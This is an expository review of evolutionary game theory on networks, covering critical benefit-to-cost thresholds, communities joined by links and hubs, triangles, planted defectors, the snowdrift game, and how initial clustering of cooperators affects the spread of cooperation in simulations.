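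Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for agents at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. A cooperator competes for gaps with agents two steps away, so it must earn more than they do on average. Its extra cost is proportional to ct₂, since t₂ measures how long it cooperates while they don't. Its extra benefit is proportional to b(t₃ − t₁), because its own neighbours are one step away and its competitors' neighbours are three steps away. Selection therefore favours cooperation when b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is greater than t₁, the threshold is

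critical b/c = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times as N − 1, N − 2 and N + N/k − 3 for a network of N agents with k neighbours each. The finite-size rule follows from these times. With 100 agents and four neighbours each, the times are 99, 98 and 122, so the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26.

A walk on a star alternates between the hub and a leaf, so three steps lead to the same places as one. This makes t₃ equal to t₁, so under these assumptions no b/c is high enough for cooperation to be favoured when the whole network is a star. Star-shaped clusters of cooperators did survive in Segovia-Martin's simulations. Joining the hubs of two large stars with a single link lowers the b/c threshold to 2.5.

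Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, generated in ten ways. About 71% had a positive threshold, which was always higher than the network's average degree. On the remaining networks, no benefit would have been large enough to favor cooperation. More links generally made cooperation harder, but thresholds varied widely even among networks with the same average degree.

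Strong ties between pairs helped cooperators most, and this protection does not come from large communities. In a large population where each agent has five equally weighted links, the threshold is 5. If one link, shared with a regular partner, has ten times the weight of each of the others, the threshold falls to about 1.9. A link's weight affects both how much its game counts and how likely the two agents are to replace each other, so a cooperator mostly helps an agent that is likely to cooperate too.

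The calculation is now practical for larger networks. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) presents a faster method and applies it to eight networks of Facebook users. However, a threshold is only the b/c at which selection starts to favour cooperation. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) cautions that the threshold alone is not enough to compare two networks, because a lower threshold doesn't necessarily mean that cooperators do better at every b/c.

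### Communities joined by a few links

If a fully linked community can't favour cooperation on its own, connecting it to others might seem to make things worse by exposing it to more defectors. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, found the opposite. They took fully linked communities of n agents, none of which favours cooperation at any b/c, and joined them by a few links. In some arrangements they added brokers, extra agents who connect one community to another. For large communities, the approximate thresholds under death-birth updating and weak selection are:

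| Arrangement | Critical b/c | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two communities, one direct link | n² | 10,000 |
| Two communities, one broker between them | 2n²/5 | 4,000 |
| Two communities, a chain of two brokers | 4n | 400 |
| Ring of ten communities | 1.25n | 125 |

The improvement is large, but a threshold of 10,000 is of little practical use, and even 125 is demanding.

Fotouhi and colleagues found the same pattern in less regular networks. In one example, they connected four random networks. Three could not favour cooperation, and the fourth had a threshold of about 43. With a 1% chance of a link between any two agents in different networks, the combined network had a threshold of about 14. They also split four real friendship networks (two from school classes, one from a karate club and one from a high school) into communities. In every case, the whole network was better for cooperation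 than any of its communities. But when two networks already favoured cooperation, combining them sometimes produced a network that favoured it less strongly.

Pires and Broom's model helps explain why links between communities matter. Their agents spend almost all their time in a home community of Q members and only rarely visit adjacent ones. A newcomer's strategy therefore either dies out or takes over its own community before it has much chance to reach another. Defectors have the advantage inside a mixed community. But once everyone in each community uses the same strategy, members of a cooperative community get higher payoffs than members of a defecting one, so they are more likely to place offspring in an adjacent community. Whether defectors spread depends on which advantage is larger.

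Death-birth updating doubles the effect of competition between communities and weakens competition within them, compared with birth-death updating. In a community of one cooperator and one defector, competition within the community disappears, because the one who dies is chosen at random and the other type takes its place.

For a group version of the donation game, in which each contribution goes only to the other members, Pires and Broom give the threshold for M equal communities. With ten members in each, it is:

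| Number of communities | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 10.76 |
| Very many | 9 |

These figures hold only under weak selection and death-birth updating, with nearly isolated communities. Under those conditions, they don't depend on which communities are adjacent, as long as all the communities are connected in some way. Under birth-death updating, cooperation never succeeds in this game, however many communities there are.

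These thresholds match the finite-size rule with k = Q − 1. The threshold b/c is 10.76 for ten nearly isolated communities of ten, and also for 100 agents with nine neighbours each on any connected network, including a random one with no communities. Allen and colleagues get the same formula for the ordinary donation game on equal islands with very weak links between them. Dividing a well-mixed population into small communities therefore greatly helps cooperators, but apparently only by limiting how many others each agent deals with. Under these assumptions, placing the same number of links at random would help just as much.

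The type of public good also matters. Suppose a contribution costs K and produces value V, of which the contributor receives an equal share. With many communities, selection favours cooperation under birth-death updating only if V/K exceeds Q. But above that ratio, the contributor's own share, V/Q, exceeds K, so there is no dilemma. Death-birth updating lowers the threshold to Q/2. When V/K is between Q/2 and Q, an individual still gains by defecting within its community, but selection favours cooperation in the population as a whole.

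### When entering and resisting need different conditions

In the donation game, cooperators and defectors receive the same benefit, b, from a cooperating partner. In many games they receive different amounts, and the condition for cooperators to invade is then no longer the same as the condition for them to resist defectors. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) gives a separate condition for each kind of invasion, based on a rare newcomer's average payoff across the groups in which it typically finds itself. Cooperators can invade if their average exceeds what a defector earns in a group of only defectors, and defectors can invade if their average exceeds what a cooperator earns in a group of only cooperators.

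For games between two players, let r be the chance that a rare newcomer's partner is of its own kind, with all other partners coming from the established population. Using the payoffs T, R, P and S from the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- Cooperators can invade if rR + (1 − r)S > P.
- Defectors can invade if rP + (1 − r)T > R.

In the donation game, these become rb > c and rb < c, so exactly one kind of newcomer can invade, except at the threshold itself. Two of van Veelen's examples, both Prisoner's Dilemmas, behave differently. At r = 0.5, the averages are:

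| T, R, P, S | Rare cooperator | Established defectors | Rare defector | Established cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 3, 2, 0.1 | 1.55 | 2 | 2.55 | 3 |
| 4.9, 3, 2, 1.9 | 2.45 | 2 | 3.45 | 3 |

With the payoffs in the top row, a cooperating partner is worth 2.9 to a cooperator but only 1.1 to a defector, so cooperators do well when they are common and badly when they are rare. They can keep defectors out if r is above about 0.09, but can enter a population of defectors only if r is above about 0.66. Between those values, neither strategy can invade, so whichever arrives first stays. This supports the claim about timing, except in a well-mixed population, where r is 0 and even established cooperators cannot keep defectors out.

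With the payoffs in the bottom row, rare cooperators and rare defectors can both invade when r is between about 0.09 and 0.66. A cooperating partner is now worth more to a defector, so each strategy does best when it is rare. Cooperators that invade therefore cannot exclude defectors, and the two coexist. The calculations assume a large population and a fixed r, so they don't describe how a particular cluster changes as defectors enter it.

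The same split can arise on a network. Ohtsuki and colleagues also derived approximate conditions for general games under death-birth updating, weak selection and large N, which we can apply to the version of the dilemma in which only the temptation T varies. With four neighbours each, selection favours a lone cooperator if T is below 25/13, or about 1.92, but opposes a lone defector only if T is below 35/23, or about 1.52. For any T between those values, a lone cooperator and a lone defector each have a better than 1/N chance of taking over. A simulation in which cooperators spread from rarity at T = 1.7 would therefore not show that they could keep out a defector who arrived later.

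## Simulations on networks with communities and triangles

The theorems on joined communities assume that payoffs have little influence on copying. Simulations can drop that assumption and use networks recorded from real people. Unless stated otherwise, agents in the following simulations play the version of the game in which only the temptation T varies, add up their payoffs from all their neighbours, and update their strategies simultaneously.

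### Two real social networks

*Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks* (Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, 2008) compared two networks. One had 1,133 email addresses at a Spanish university, with a link between any two that had sent messages to each other. The other had 10,680 users of the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with a link between any two who had signed each other's keys. The networks had almost the same clustering coefficient, 0.25 and 0.26. All agents used unconditional imitation, and half of them, chosen at random, began as cooperators.

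On the email network, cooperation fell from nearly 100% to about 15% as T rose from just above 1 to close to 2. On the PGP network, cooperation varied by at most 10% until T reached 2. Both networks helped cooperators, who would have disappeared in a well-mixed population.

Lozano and colleagues then swapped links at random while leaving each agent's number of neighbours unchanged. The two networks now gave similar results, so the numbers of neighbours could not explain the original difference. The real PGP links supported more cooperation than the swapped ones at high T but less at low T, and the real email links had the opposite effect.

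They proposed that the communities explain this. Communities in the email network had many links to one another, and the members of each were about equally well connected. Communities in the PGP network had few links to one another, and many contained a local hub, a member linked to much of the community. Most members of such a community can copy the hub directly. If an outsider converts a member with few links, the hub's influence makes it harder for the new strategy to spread.

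To test this, they built networks of 10,000 agents in 75 communities, with or without local hubs and with few or many links between communities. With hubs and few links between communities, cooperation was insensitive to T, as in the PGP network. Without hubs and with many links between communities, cooperation fell as T rose, as in the email network. These artificial networks had few triangles, with clustering coefficients below 0.1. This matters because swapping links in the real networks had destroyed both triangles and communities, so that test alone could not separate their effects.

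### Planting defectors in key positions

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Community connectivity and heterogeneity*, tested whether established cooperators can withstand new defectors. They started with everyone cooperating on the same two networks, then converted the agents who lay on the largest number of shortest paths between others, as someone might bribe or blackmail key people in an organisation. These defectors followed the same copying rule as everyone else, so they could switch back to cooperating.

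On the email network, one defector in the most central position could end all cooperation if T was high enough. Converting about 0.5% of the agents (roughly six) ended it at any T. On the PGP network, ending cooperation completely required converting at least a quarter of the agents. Choosing the agents with the most neighbours instead gave similar results.

The PGP network still lost cooperators in smaller attacks. Defection mostly stayed in the communities where it started, so the total number of cooperators declined gradually as more defectors were planted. A few defectors endangered individual communities but not the population as a whole.

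On the email network, adding defectors sometimes did less damage. Lozano and colleagues explain this with a network of 13 agents, in which a central agent is linked to one member of each of three four-member communities. Call these three members the contacts. The final numbers of cooperators are:

| Planted defectors | T below 1.5 | T above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0 |
| Centre and one contact | 10 | 0 |
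| Centre and two contacts | 5 | 5 |
| Centre and all three contacts | 0 | 0 |

A lone defector at the centre earns 3T, while each contact earns 3. All three contacts therefore switch to defecting, and their communities follow. If one contact also starts as a defector, the centre earns only 2T. When T is below 1.5, this is less than the 3 that each of the other two contacts earns, so they keep cooperating. The centre eventually copies them, and the defecting contact then copies the centre. Both initial defectors end up cooperating, but the three companions that the contact had converted continue to defect. Counting only the initial defectors who switched back would miss these three.

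### Contained or trapped?

Having few links between communities keeps defectors from spreading from one to another, but it can also keep cooperators from spreading. In the artificial networks that resembled the PGP network, half the agents began as cooperators and about half were cooperating at the end, at every value of T. This stability may preserve communities of defectors equally well, so it doesn't show that cooperators have an advantage.

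Two other results from Lozano and colleagues suggest that cooperators were partly confined to their communities. Communities with no links between them always had less cooperation than connected ones. Cooperation was also high in networks that combined local hubs with many links between communities. Having few such links may therefore be best for protecting a population that already cooperates, but not for spreading cooperation in one that starts with a mix of cooperators and defectors.

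In *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators*, Brask and Brask (2024) examined what happens at the links between clusters. They simulated 1,000 agents, half of whom began as cooperators, with an average of ten neighbours each. Under proportional imitation, each agent compared itself with one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference.

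Some of the networks were random, without large hubs. On these, starting the cooperators in the best-connected half of the positions rather than in random ones made almost no difference. Brask and Brask then rewired the links so that agents mostly had neighbours about as well connected as themselves, which produced groups joined by narrow bridges. After this rewiring, starting the cooperators in the best-connected positions kept their average final share above about 20% for all T up to 2.

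Defectors took over one group quickly, stopped at a bridge for a long time, and then sometimes crossed it and took over the next group. The share of cooperators after 10,000 rounds therefore depends partly on when the simulation ended. Even a share of 20% is a large drop from the initial 50%.

This protection depended on keeping defectors out of the cooperators' groups at the start. In another set of runs, well-connected agents were more likely, but not certain, to begin as cooperators. Some defectors therefore started inside the cooperative groups, and the benefit disappeared. Brask and Brask call these defectors "Trojan horses" because barriers between groups can't keep them out if they start inside.

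Simulations of agents who react to their partners also suggest that links between communities can help. *Network Modularity is essential for evolution of cooperation under uncertainty* (Gianetto and Heydari, 2015) simulated repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas on 21 networks, most with 24 agents. Each agent started with random tendencies to cooperate on the first move, after a partner cooperated, and after a partner defected. Agents then imitated more successful neighbours. All three tendencies generally ended higher on networks with greater modularity, which measures how far the share of links inside communities exceeds the share expected by chance.

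In a follow-up, *Sparse cliques trump scale-free networks in coordination and competition*, Gianetto and Heydari (2016) started with a network of small, tightly linked groups and added single links between adjacent groups. Each new link raised agents' tendency to return cooperation by about 1%, measured against a fully linked network and averaged over four games. But some highly modular networks did much worse because the links within their groups were too dense. These results are only indirect evidence about unconditional cooperators, since the agents could also limit exploitation by answering defection with defection.

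### Communities joined through their hubs

Cooperation can spread between communities without exposing most of their members to outsiders if only the hubs have outside links. Cooper, Lewis-Pye and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing social cooperation*, simulated such a network. Agents joined it one at a time. Most entered an existing community and linked only to its members, preferring those who already had many links. Each of the others started a new community, became its hub and linked to earlier hubs. In the main version, about 7% of agents were hubs, so communities averaged about 14 members.

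Cooper and colleagues simulated networks of 30,000 agents with T at 1.7, starting with either half or a quarter of the agents as cooperators. Each agent compared its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and was more likely to copy the neighbour the more that neighbour had earned, though it could occasionally copy one who had earned less. After 5,000 rounds, almost everyone was usually cooperating. On comparison networks that also had hubs but no communities, cooperation ended high in some runs and low in others under the same conditions.

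Cooper and colleagues show how this happens in a simpler simulation of a single community. They fixed the hub's strategy and made every agent that compared itself with the hub copy it. About 30% of agents began as cooperators. A defecting hub earned more than a cooperating hub at first, but its neighbours then copied it, which left it fewer cooperators to exploit. A cooperating hub earned more as its neighbours copied it. After 2,000 rounds, no other agent cooperated in any run with a defecting hub, while every agent cooperated in most runs with a cooperating hub.

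When hubs are linked to each other and can change strategy, defecting hubs therefore tend to copy richer cooperating hubs, and their communities follow. Cooperation can spread widely between communities this way. In the fixed-hub runs, however, a defecting hub that never switches can keep its whole community defecting. Its low payoff should make other hubs unlikely to copy it, but Cooper and colleagues did not test this by putting such a hub in a network that already cooperated.

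The number of outside links ordinary members have also matters. Cooper and colleagues varied the chance that a new member would choose each neighbour from its own community instead of from the whole network. Cooperation was generally lowest when this chance was about one half. When new members formed more than two links each, cooperation was high only if almost all of these links stayed inside the community.

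Hubs can also hold cooperators together on networks that were not built from communities. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues simulated 4,000 agents who had four neighbours on average and updated their strategies by proportional imitation. Half of the agents started as cooperators and half as defectors. They compared random networks with scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most agents have few. After the population settled, they identified the agents who cooperated in all of the next 10,000 rounds.

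On scale-free networks, these permanent cooperators always formed a single cluster that included the hubs. On random networks, they formed several clusters over a wide range of T, and more of the permanent cooperators had neighbours who kept switching strategy. Cooperation also collapsed more abruptly on random networks.

A cluster of cooperators is permanent if its members never copy a defector. A member with m cooperating neighbours earns m, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nT, so the member never copies that defector if nT is no more than m. At T = 1.7, a hub with 50 cooperating neighbours never copies a defector who has 29 or fewer. Gianetto and Heydari derive a stricter condition for the worst case, in which all of the defector's neighbours cooperate. The cooperator then needs more than T times as many cooperating neighbours as the defector has neighbours in total.

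### What triangles add

In *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008) varied the number of triangles while keeping the degree distribution the same, to isolate the effect of triangles. Each network had 5,000 agents, and clustering coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.65. The agents used proportional imitation, and each of the 1,000 runs per setting had a new network and new starting strategies.

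At a clustering coefficient of 0.65, almost everyone cooperated for T up to 2. Without triangles, cooperation declined steadily as T rose. But as T rose from 2 to 2.5, cooperation collapsed on the highly clustered networks, while networks with few triangles kept some cooperators at higher values of T. The game also changes once T exceeds 2, because a defector and the cooperator it exploits then earn more in total than two cooperators do.

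Assenza and colleagues explain the benefit by looking at agents with few links. On a highly clustered network, those attached to the same hub are often linked to each other. If the hub defects, they still earn something from one another, which makes them less likely to copy it immediately.

To explain the abrupt collapse, Assenza and colleagues compared networks that had ended with the same share of cooperators, either 35% or 5%. In networks without triangles, almost all agents above a certain degree still cooperated, and defectors were concentrated among the less connected. In networks with many triangles, defectors appeared at every degree, including among the hubs. The comparison uses final populations at different temptations to defect. They did not plant defectors among established cooperators and follow their spread, so the pattern is only indirect evidence of how an invasion proceeds.

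More triangles do not always help cooperation, even at low temptation. *The topological issues of cooperation* reports simulations of 1,000 to 10,000 agents, all with the same number of neighbours (k = 4, 6 or 8), on networks ranging from regular grids and rings to random networks. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = T and c = T − 1, and most of the published results use unconditional imitation.

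When half the agents began as cooperators, regular networks ended with more cooperation than fully random ones. Between these extremes, cooperation often rose and fell as the clustering coefficient increased. On rings, rewiring a few links sharply reduced cooperation. A cluster of cooperators on a ring can only grow at its two ends, so a few rewired links can stop its growth.

Triangles also cannot explain the whole advantage of regular networks. When agents have four neighbours, the square grid and the random network both have a clustering coefficient of about zero, yet cooperation was much higher on the grid. The grid's loops of four agents or the longer distances between its agents may explain the difference.

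When only 10% began as cooperators, they died out in more runs on regular networks than on random ones. The reason is easiest to see with eight neighbours each, b = 9 and c = 1:

| Cluster of cooperators | Best-earning member | Best-placed defector outside |
|---|---|---|
| Three on the grid | at most 10 | 18 or 27 |
| Square of four on the grid | 19 | 18 |
| Row of three on a random network | 10 | 9 |

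A cluster of three cooperators on the grid always has a defecting neighbour that touches at least two of them and earns more than any of the three, so the cluster disappears, whereas a square of four grows. On a random network, a defector usually touches only one of the three cooperators, so the cluster survives and the middle cooperator converts its other neighbours.

When cooperators are rare, clusters of three are much more common than squares of four. If 10% of agents start as cooperators, the chance that four particular agents forming a square all cooperate is 1 in 10,000, while about one agent in 54 is a cooperator with at least two cooperating neighbours. Stray cooperators destroy some of these clusters of three, but random networks still have far more places from which cooperation might spread. Triangles help a large enough cluster by linking its members, but they also let a single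 outsider exploit several members of a small cluster.

Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, report that cooperators survive over a wider range of payoffs on random networks with equal numbers of neighbours than on grids. They call this surprising because compact clusters are harder to form there. Segovia-Martin's simulations with unconditional imitation mostly gave the opposite result when T was below 5/3.

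### Summed payoffs and copying rules

The advantage of hubs depends heavily on agents comparing total payoffs. Suppose a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours: 49 cooperators and one defector with no other neighbours. The hub earns 49 in total and the defector earns T. If agents compare average payoffs instead, the hub earns 0.98 per neighbour and the defector still earns T, so the hub may copy the defector at any T above 1.

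Lozano, Cooper, Gómez-Gardeñes, Assenza, Brask and their colleagues all summed each agent's payoffs. Cooper and colleagues write that if payoffs were averaged, hubs might need some other source of influence to maintain the same cooperation. When Gianetto and Heydari averaged payoffs in their 2016 study, cooperation across the four games taken together was lower on a scale-free network than on a fully linked one, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone it was still higher. Summing and averaging rank agents identically when everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a grid.

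Hubs also benefit from a game in which exploited cooperators lose nothing. A cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate, earns 10 in this game. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, it receives 50 from those ten but loses 50 by helping all its neighbours, so it earns nothing. Lozano and Cooper and their colleagues found similar results when exploited cooperators lost a little, but that does not establish how hubs would do if helping each neighbour substantially reduced their payoff.

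The copying rule can decide whether a small cluster survives. The isolated 3×3 block lasts indefinitely at T = 1.7 under unconditional imitation, but under proportional imitation it is vulnerable at any T above 1. At T = 1.7, for example, a corner cooperator, earning 3, may compare itself with a neighbouring defector earning 5.1 instead of with the centre, and copy that defector.

When Lozano and colleagues repeated their first study with proportional imitation, the difference between the networks remained, but cooperation fell more abruptly on the email network and somewhat more steeply on the PGP network. Their experiments with planted defectors used unconditional imitation, so the PGP network might tolerate fewer than a quarter of its agents defecting if copying were less predictable. *The topological issues of cooperation* found that clustering had similar effects under unconditional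 imitation and a random rule, including the reversal when few agents began as cooperators.

### When spatial structure reduces cooperation

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 that spatial structure can reduce cooperation in a different game, the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth b to each of them and takes a total effort of c, with b greater than c. If both shovel, they share the work. If only one does, that driver does all of it. Shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck, so each driver's best choice is the opposite of the other's.

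Cooperators can therefore survive without a network. Doebeli and Hauert give the stable share of cooperators in a well-mixed population as 1 − c/(2b − c). With b = 9 and c = 8, this is 20%. A lone cooperator in a large population of defectors earns 1 per game, while the defectors earn almost nothing on average because they rarely meet it.

On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, the same lone cooperator earns 4 in total. But it competes with the four defectors around it, who each earn 9 from its shovelling. A defector's offspring will probably replace it, even though cooperators could have spread from the same starting point in a well-mixed population.

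Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, simulates agents on grids whose neighbours compete to replace them according to how much more they earned. In the snowdrift game, cooperation fell below its level in a well-mixed population, and cooperators died out when costs were high. Surviving cooperators formed thin, branching clusters, which EvoLudo attributes to the advantage of doing the opposite of one's neighbours, since this favours a fine mixture of the two strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same replacement rule let cooperators survive in compact clusters when costs were low enough. The contrast between the games persisted on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, and whether agents updated together or one at a time.

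## Simulations in which cooperators cluster before they meet defectors

Cooperators who form a community before defectors arrive can build clusters without being exploited. As a result, they may have more cooperating neighbours, belong to a larger cluster, or be more numerous. These advantages tend to occur together, including in slow-growing groups of people and in colonies that start from a few founder cells.

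### Separating arrangement from numbers

An experimenter could separate the effect of clustering from the effect of numbers by letting a community of cooperators develop and then adding the same number of defectors under three conditions. In one condition, the community stays as it is. In another, the experimenter first shuffles everyone's position, which keeps the number of cooperators the same but breaks up their clusters. In the third, the experimenter first splits the community into smaller clusters. If the shuffled cooperators did as well as the intact community, the head start would have helped cooperators only by increasing their numbers.

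Nowak and May's grid with eight neighbours shows what such a test could reveal. Suppose 36 cooperators start among defectors at T = 1.7, under unconditional imitation:

| Arrangement | Largest cluster | Share of cooperators' neighbours who cooperate | Cooperators left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 6×6 block | 36 | 76% | 36 |
| One 2×18 strip | 36 | 60% | 0 |
| Four distant 3×3 blocks | 9 | 56% | 36 |
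| All far apart | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The strip is four times as large as a 3×3 block and has slightly better assortment, yet it disappears in one round. No cooperator in the strip has only cooperating neighbours, so the best-earning ones get 5, while the defectors along its sides get 5.1. In each 3×3 block, the central cooperator has only cooperating neighbours and earns 8. Neither cluster size nor average assortment predicts the result here. The number of cooperators doesn't predict it either, since a thousand lone cooperators with only defectors around them disappear as quickly as one.

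In the donation game on this grid, a 3×3 block of cooperators can grow at b/c ratios somewhat below 8, where a 2×2 block disappears. McAvity and colleagues calculate that a 2×2 block resists defectors when b/c is above 8, and they see no advantage in a larger cluster. That is right for ratios above 8, where even the 2×2 block grows.

### Thresholds for any starting arrangement

Under weak selection, the same comparison has an exact answer. Chen and colleagues derived the b/c above which selection raises the cooperators' chance of taking over from any given starting arrangement. Their result covers death-birth updating on networks where all N agents have k neighbours. With counts in place of the averages in their formula, it becomes

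critical b/c = [k·n(N − n) − E] / [n(N − n) − E − M/k]

Here n is the number of cooperators and E is the number of links between a cooperator and a defector. M counts the cases in which a cooperator and a defector share a neighbour, and so would compete to replace that neighbour if it died. If the denominator is zero or negative, no b/c is high enough. Clustering lowers the threshold by reducing both E and M.

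In *Fixation properties of multiple cooperator configurations on regular graphs*, Richter (2018) analysed several networks of 12 agents, each with three neighbours. The table below gives the thresholds for one network that contains four triangles. The last column is calculated for b = 5, c = 1 and a reproductive rate that rises by a thousandth with each unit of payoff.

| Initial cooperators | E | M | Critical b/c | Chance of taking over |
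|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 6 | 5.0 | 8.33% |
| Three in a triangle | 3 | 12 | 3.9 | 25.09% |
| Three far apart | 9 | 18 | 6.0 | 24.95% |

At b/c = 5, selection helps the three cooperators in a triangle and harms the three who are far apart, but this effect is tiny compared with that of numbers. Even without selection, n cooperators take over with probability n/N, so going from one cooperator to three roughly triples the chance of takeover, however they are arranged. Under weak selection, a community that used its head start to multiply would gain far more than one that only rearranged itself.

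More cooperators do not necessarily lower the threshold. If the experimenter places them at random, the threshold is the same for any number of cooperators. On one network described by Chen and colleagues, a lone cooperator has a threshold of 28, but a particular arrangement of several cooperators can't be favoured at any b/c. On another, no lone cooperator can be favoured, but one arrangement of several has a threshold of 42.

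The formula also applies to defectors who enter an established community, because the threshold stays the same if all agents swap strategies. Suppose nine of the 12 agents cooperate and b/c is 5. Selection favours the cooperators if the three defectors form a triangle, but favours the defectors if they are far apart. Defectors who arrive together have fewer cooperators to exploit, so a community that withstands a group of them at its edge may still be vulnerable to the same number scattered inside it.

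Richter found that in networks of up to 26 agents, thresholds were generally lower when cooperators were closer together on average. The arrangement hardly matters in large populations, because Chen and colleagues proved that every threshold approaches k, the number of neighbours, as the population size N grows. On a grid of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each, their formula gives 4.001 for a 3×3 block of cooperators and 4.002 for nine cooperators who are far apart. Under unconditional imitation, however, this difference in arrangement can determine whether the nine cooperators spread or vanish.

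### The enduring and expanding periods

When payoffs strongly influence copying, a run that begins with a random mixture of cooperators and defectors often passes through two stages, described by Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2013) in *Insight into the so-called spatial reciprocity*. In the first, the enduring period, defectors exploit the scattered cooperators and cooperation falls. In the expanding period that follows, the surviving clusters of cooperators convert the defectors around them and cooperation recovers.

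Schweitzer and colleagues simulated 1,600 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. Half of the agents started as cooperators. Cooperation first shrank to a few small clusters surrounded by defectors. These clusters then grew until cooperators were the majority, although defectors never disappeared.

Wang and colleagues found that the final level of cooperation depends on whether a "perfect" cluster exists by the end of the enduring period and on how that cluster then expands. A perfect cluster is the smallest patch of cooperators from which cooperation can spread. On the grid with eight neighbours, a 2×2 block is large enough when the temptation T is below 3/2, but higher values of T require a larger patch. Under deterministic copying, the cluster's edges stay smooth as it grows, and cooperators can dominate. Random copying makes the edges rough, and cooperators do less well.

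A head start lets cooperators skip the enduring period. This should matter most when that period would otherwise destroy every cluster. If a few perfect clusters would survive it anyway, cooperation can still spread from them, and the head start may do little more than save time.

*Influence of bolstering network reciprocity* reached a similar conclusion after comparing many variants of the model on a grid with eight neighbours, all under unconditional imitation.

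This 2018 review used regressions to test two predictors of final cooperation: the shape of the clusters left after the enduring period, and the ability of a single perfect cluster to expand. The first predictor describes clusters that have already survived defectors, so it can't show whether those clusters would have done better if they had formed before the defectors arrived.

### When more initial cooperators lead to less cooperation

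Starting with more cooperators can even lead to less cooperation in the end. Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, simulated 10,000 agents under unconditional imitation and varied the share who began as cooperators. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2, cooperation ended highest when about 15% cooperated at the start and lower when 85% did.

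When 15% of the population started as cooperators, defectors quickly eliminated most of them, but the few surviving clusters had room to expand and grew to cover nearly the whole grid. When 85% started as cooperators, many clusters survived and blocked each other's growth, with defectors trapped between them.

The payoffs when b = 5 and c = 1 suggest why. A defector beside the straight edge of a single cluster touches one cooperator and earns 5. That cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 11, so the defector copies it. In a narrow gap between clusters, a defector may touch three cooperators and earn 15, and it keeps defecting because no cooperator beside it can earn more than 11. More clusters create more of these gaps.

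Shigaki and colleagues also tracked the size, number and shape of the clusters. They measured shape by comparing the links inside a cluster with its links to defectors, so compact clusters scored higher. When cooperators started at 15% of the population, their clusters became larger, fewer and more compact throughout the run. When they started at 85%, their clusters first became smaller, more numerous and less compact, and these trends reversed only in the expanding period.

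When fewer than about 15% of the population began as cooperators, most runs ended with no cooperators, so the best starting share was close to the point where cooperation usually failed. The advantage of a low share depended on the network. On scale-free networks, starting with more cooperators usually led to more cooperation, because cooperators were more likely to occupy the hubs.

### Giving cooperators time to gather

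In models where agents move, cooperators can have time to cluster without increasing in number. In Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, agents occupied half the sites on a grid, and half the agents began as cooperators. In each round, two neighbours played the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator that met a defector moved to an empty site nearby if it could, and when two defectors met, one moved. After a number of rounds, every agent compared its payoff with a neighbour's and could change strategy.

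Between these updates, the number of cooperators stayed fixed while their arrangement changed. With few rounds between updates, cooperators had little time to gather and died out, but with many rounds they took over the whole population. With an intermediate number of rounds, either side could win, depending on whether some clusters grew large enough before defectors broke them up.

Playing more rounds between updates gave cooperators more time to gather, but also more time to earn payoffs from each other once clustered. When agents could not move, however, more rounds reduced cooperation, so the benefit depended on movement. This is fairly good evidence that clustering early can help cooperators even without greater numbers. The simulations did not quite test clustering before defectors arrive, because defectors were present and moving throughout.

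In *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (2009), agents moved to places where they expected higher payoffs. Cooperation spread suddenly once a single cluster of cooperators above a critical size had formed by chance, even though random changes of strategy turned cooperators into defectors much more often than the reverse.

Defectors can weaken such clusters if they adapt at the same time as cooperators. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) trained agents to move around a ring with a shared resource. Cooperators scored 0.94 on its measure of clustering when they moved randomly, 24.7 when only they learned how to move, and 7.9 when defectors learned at the same rate. When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, their clusters formed bands that travelled around the ring in all ten training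 runs at each of two pairs of learning rates. The clustering measure does not show whether cooperators would survive if agents could change strategy.

### When the start is forgotten

Cooperators can lose even a large initial advantage if their borders with defectors never stop moving. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) reports simulations of Nowak and May's version with self-play. With T above 9/5, random starts led to an average of about 32% cooperators, the same as Nowak and May had estimated for a single defector among cooperators. Holding almost the whole grid at the start therefore gave cooperators no lasting advantage over a random mixture, at least until the pattern on a finite grid begins to repeat.

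Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each. In one version, all the cooperators began in a central block, and in another they were scattered at random. The block gradually broke up, and both populations reached the same changing mixture, with about 35% cooperating.

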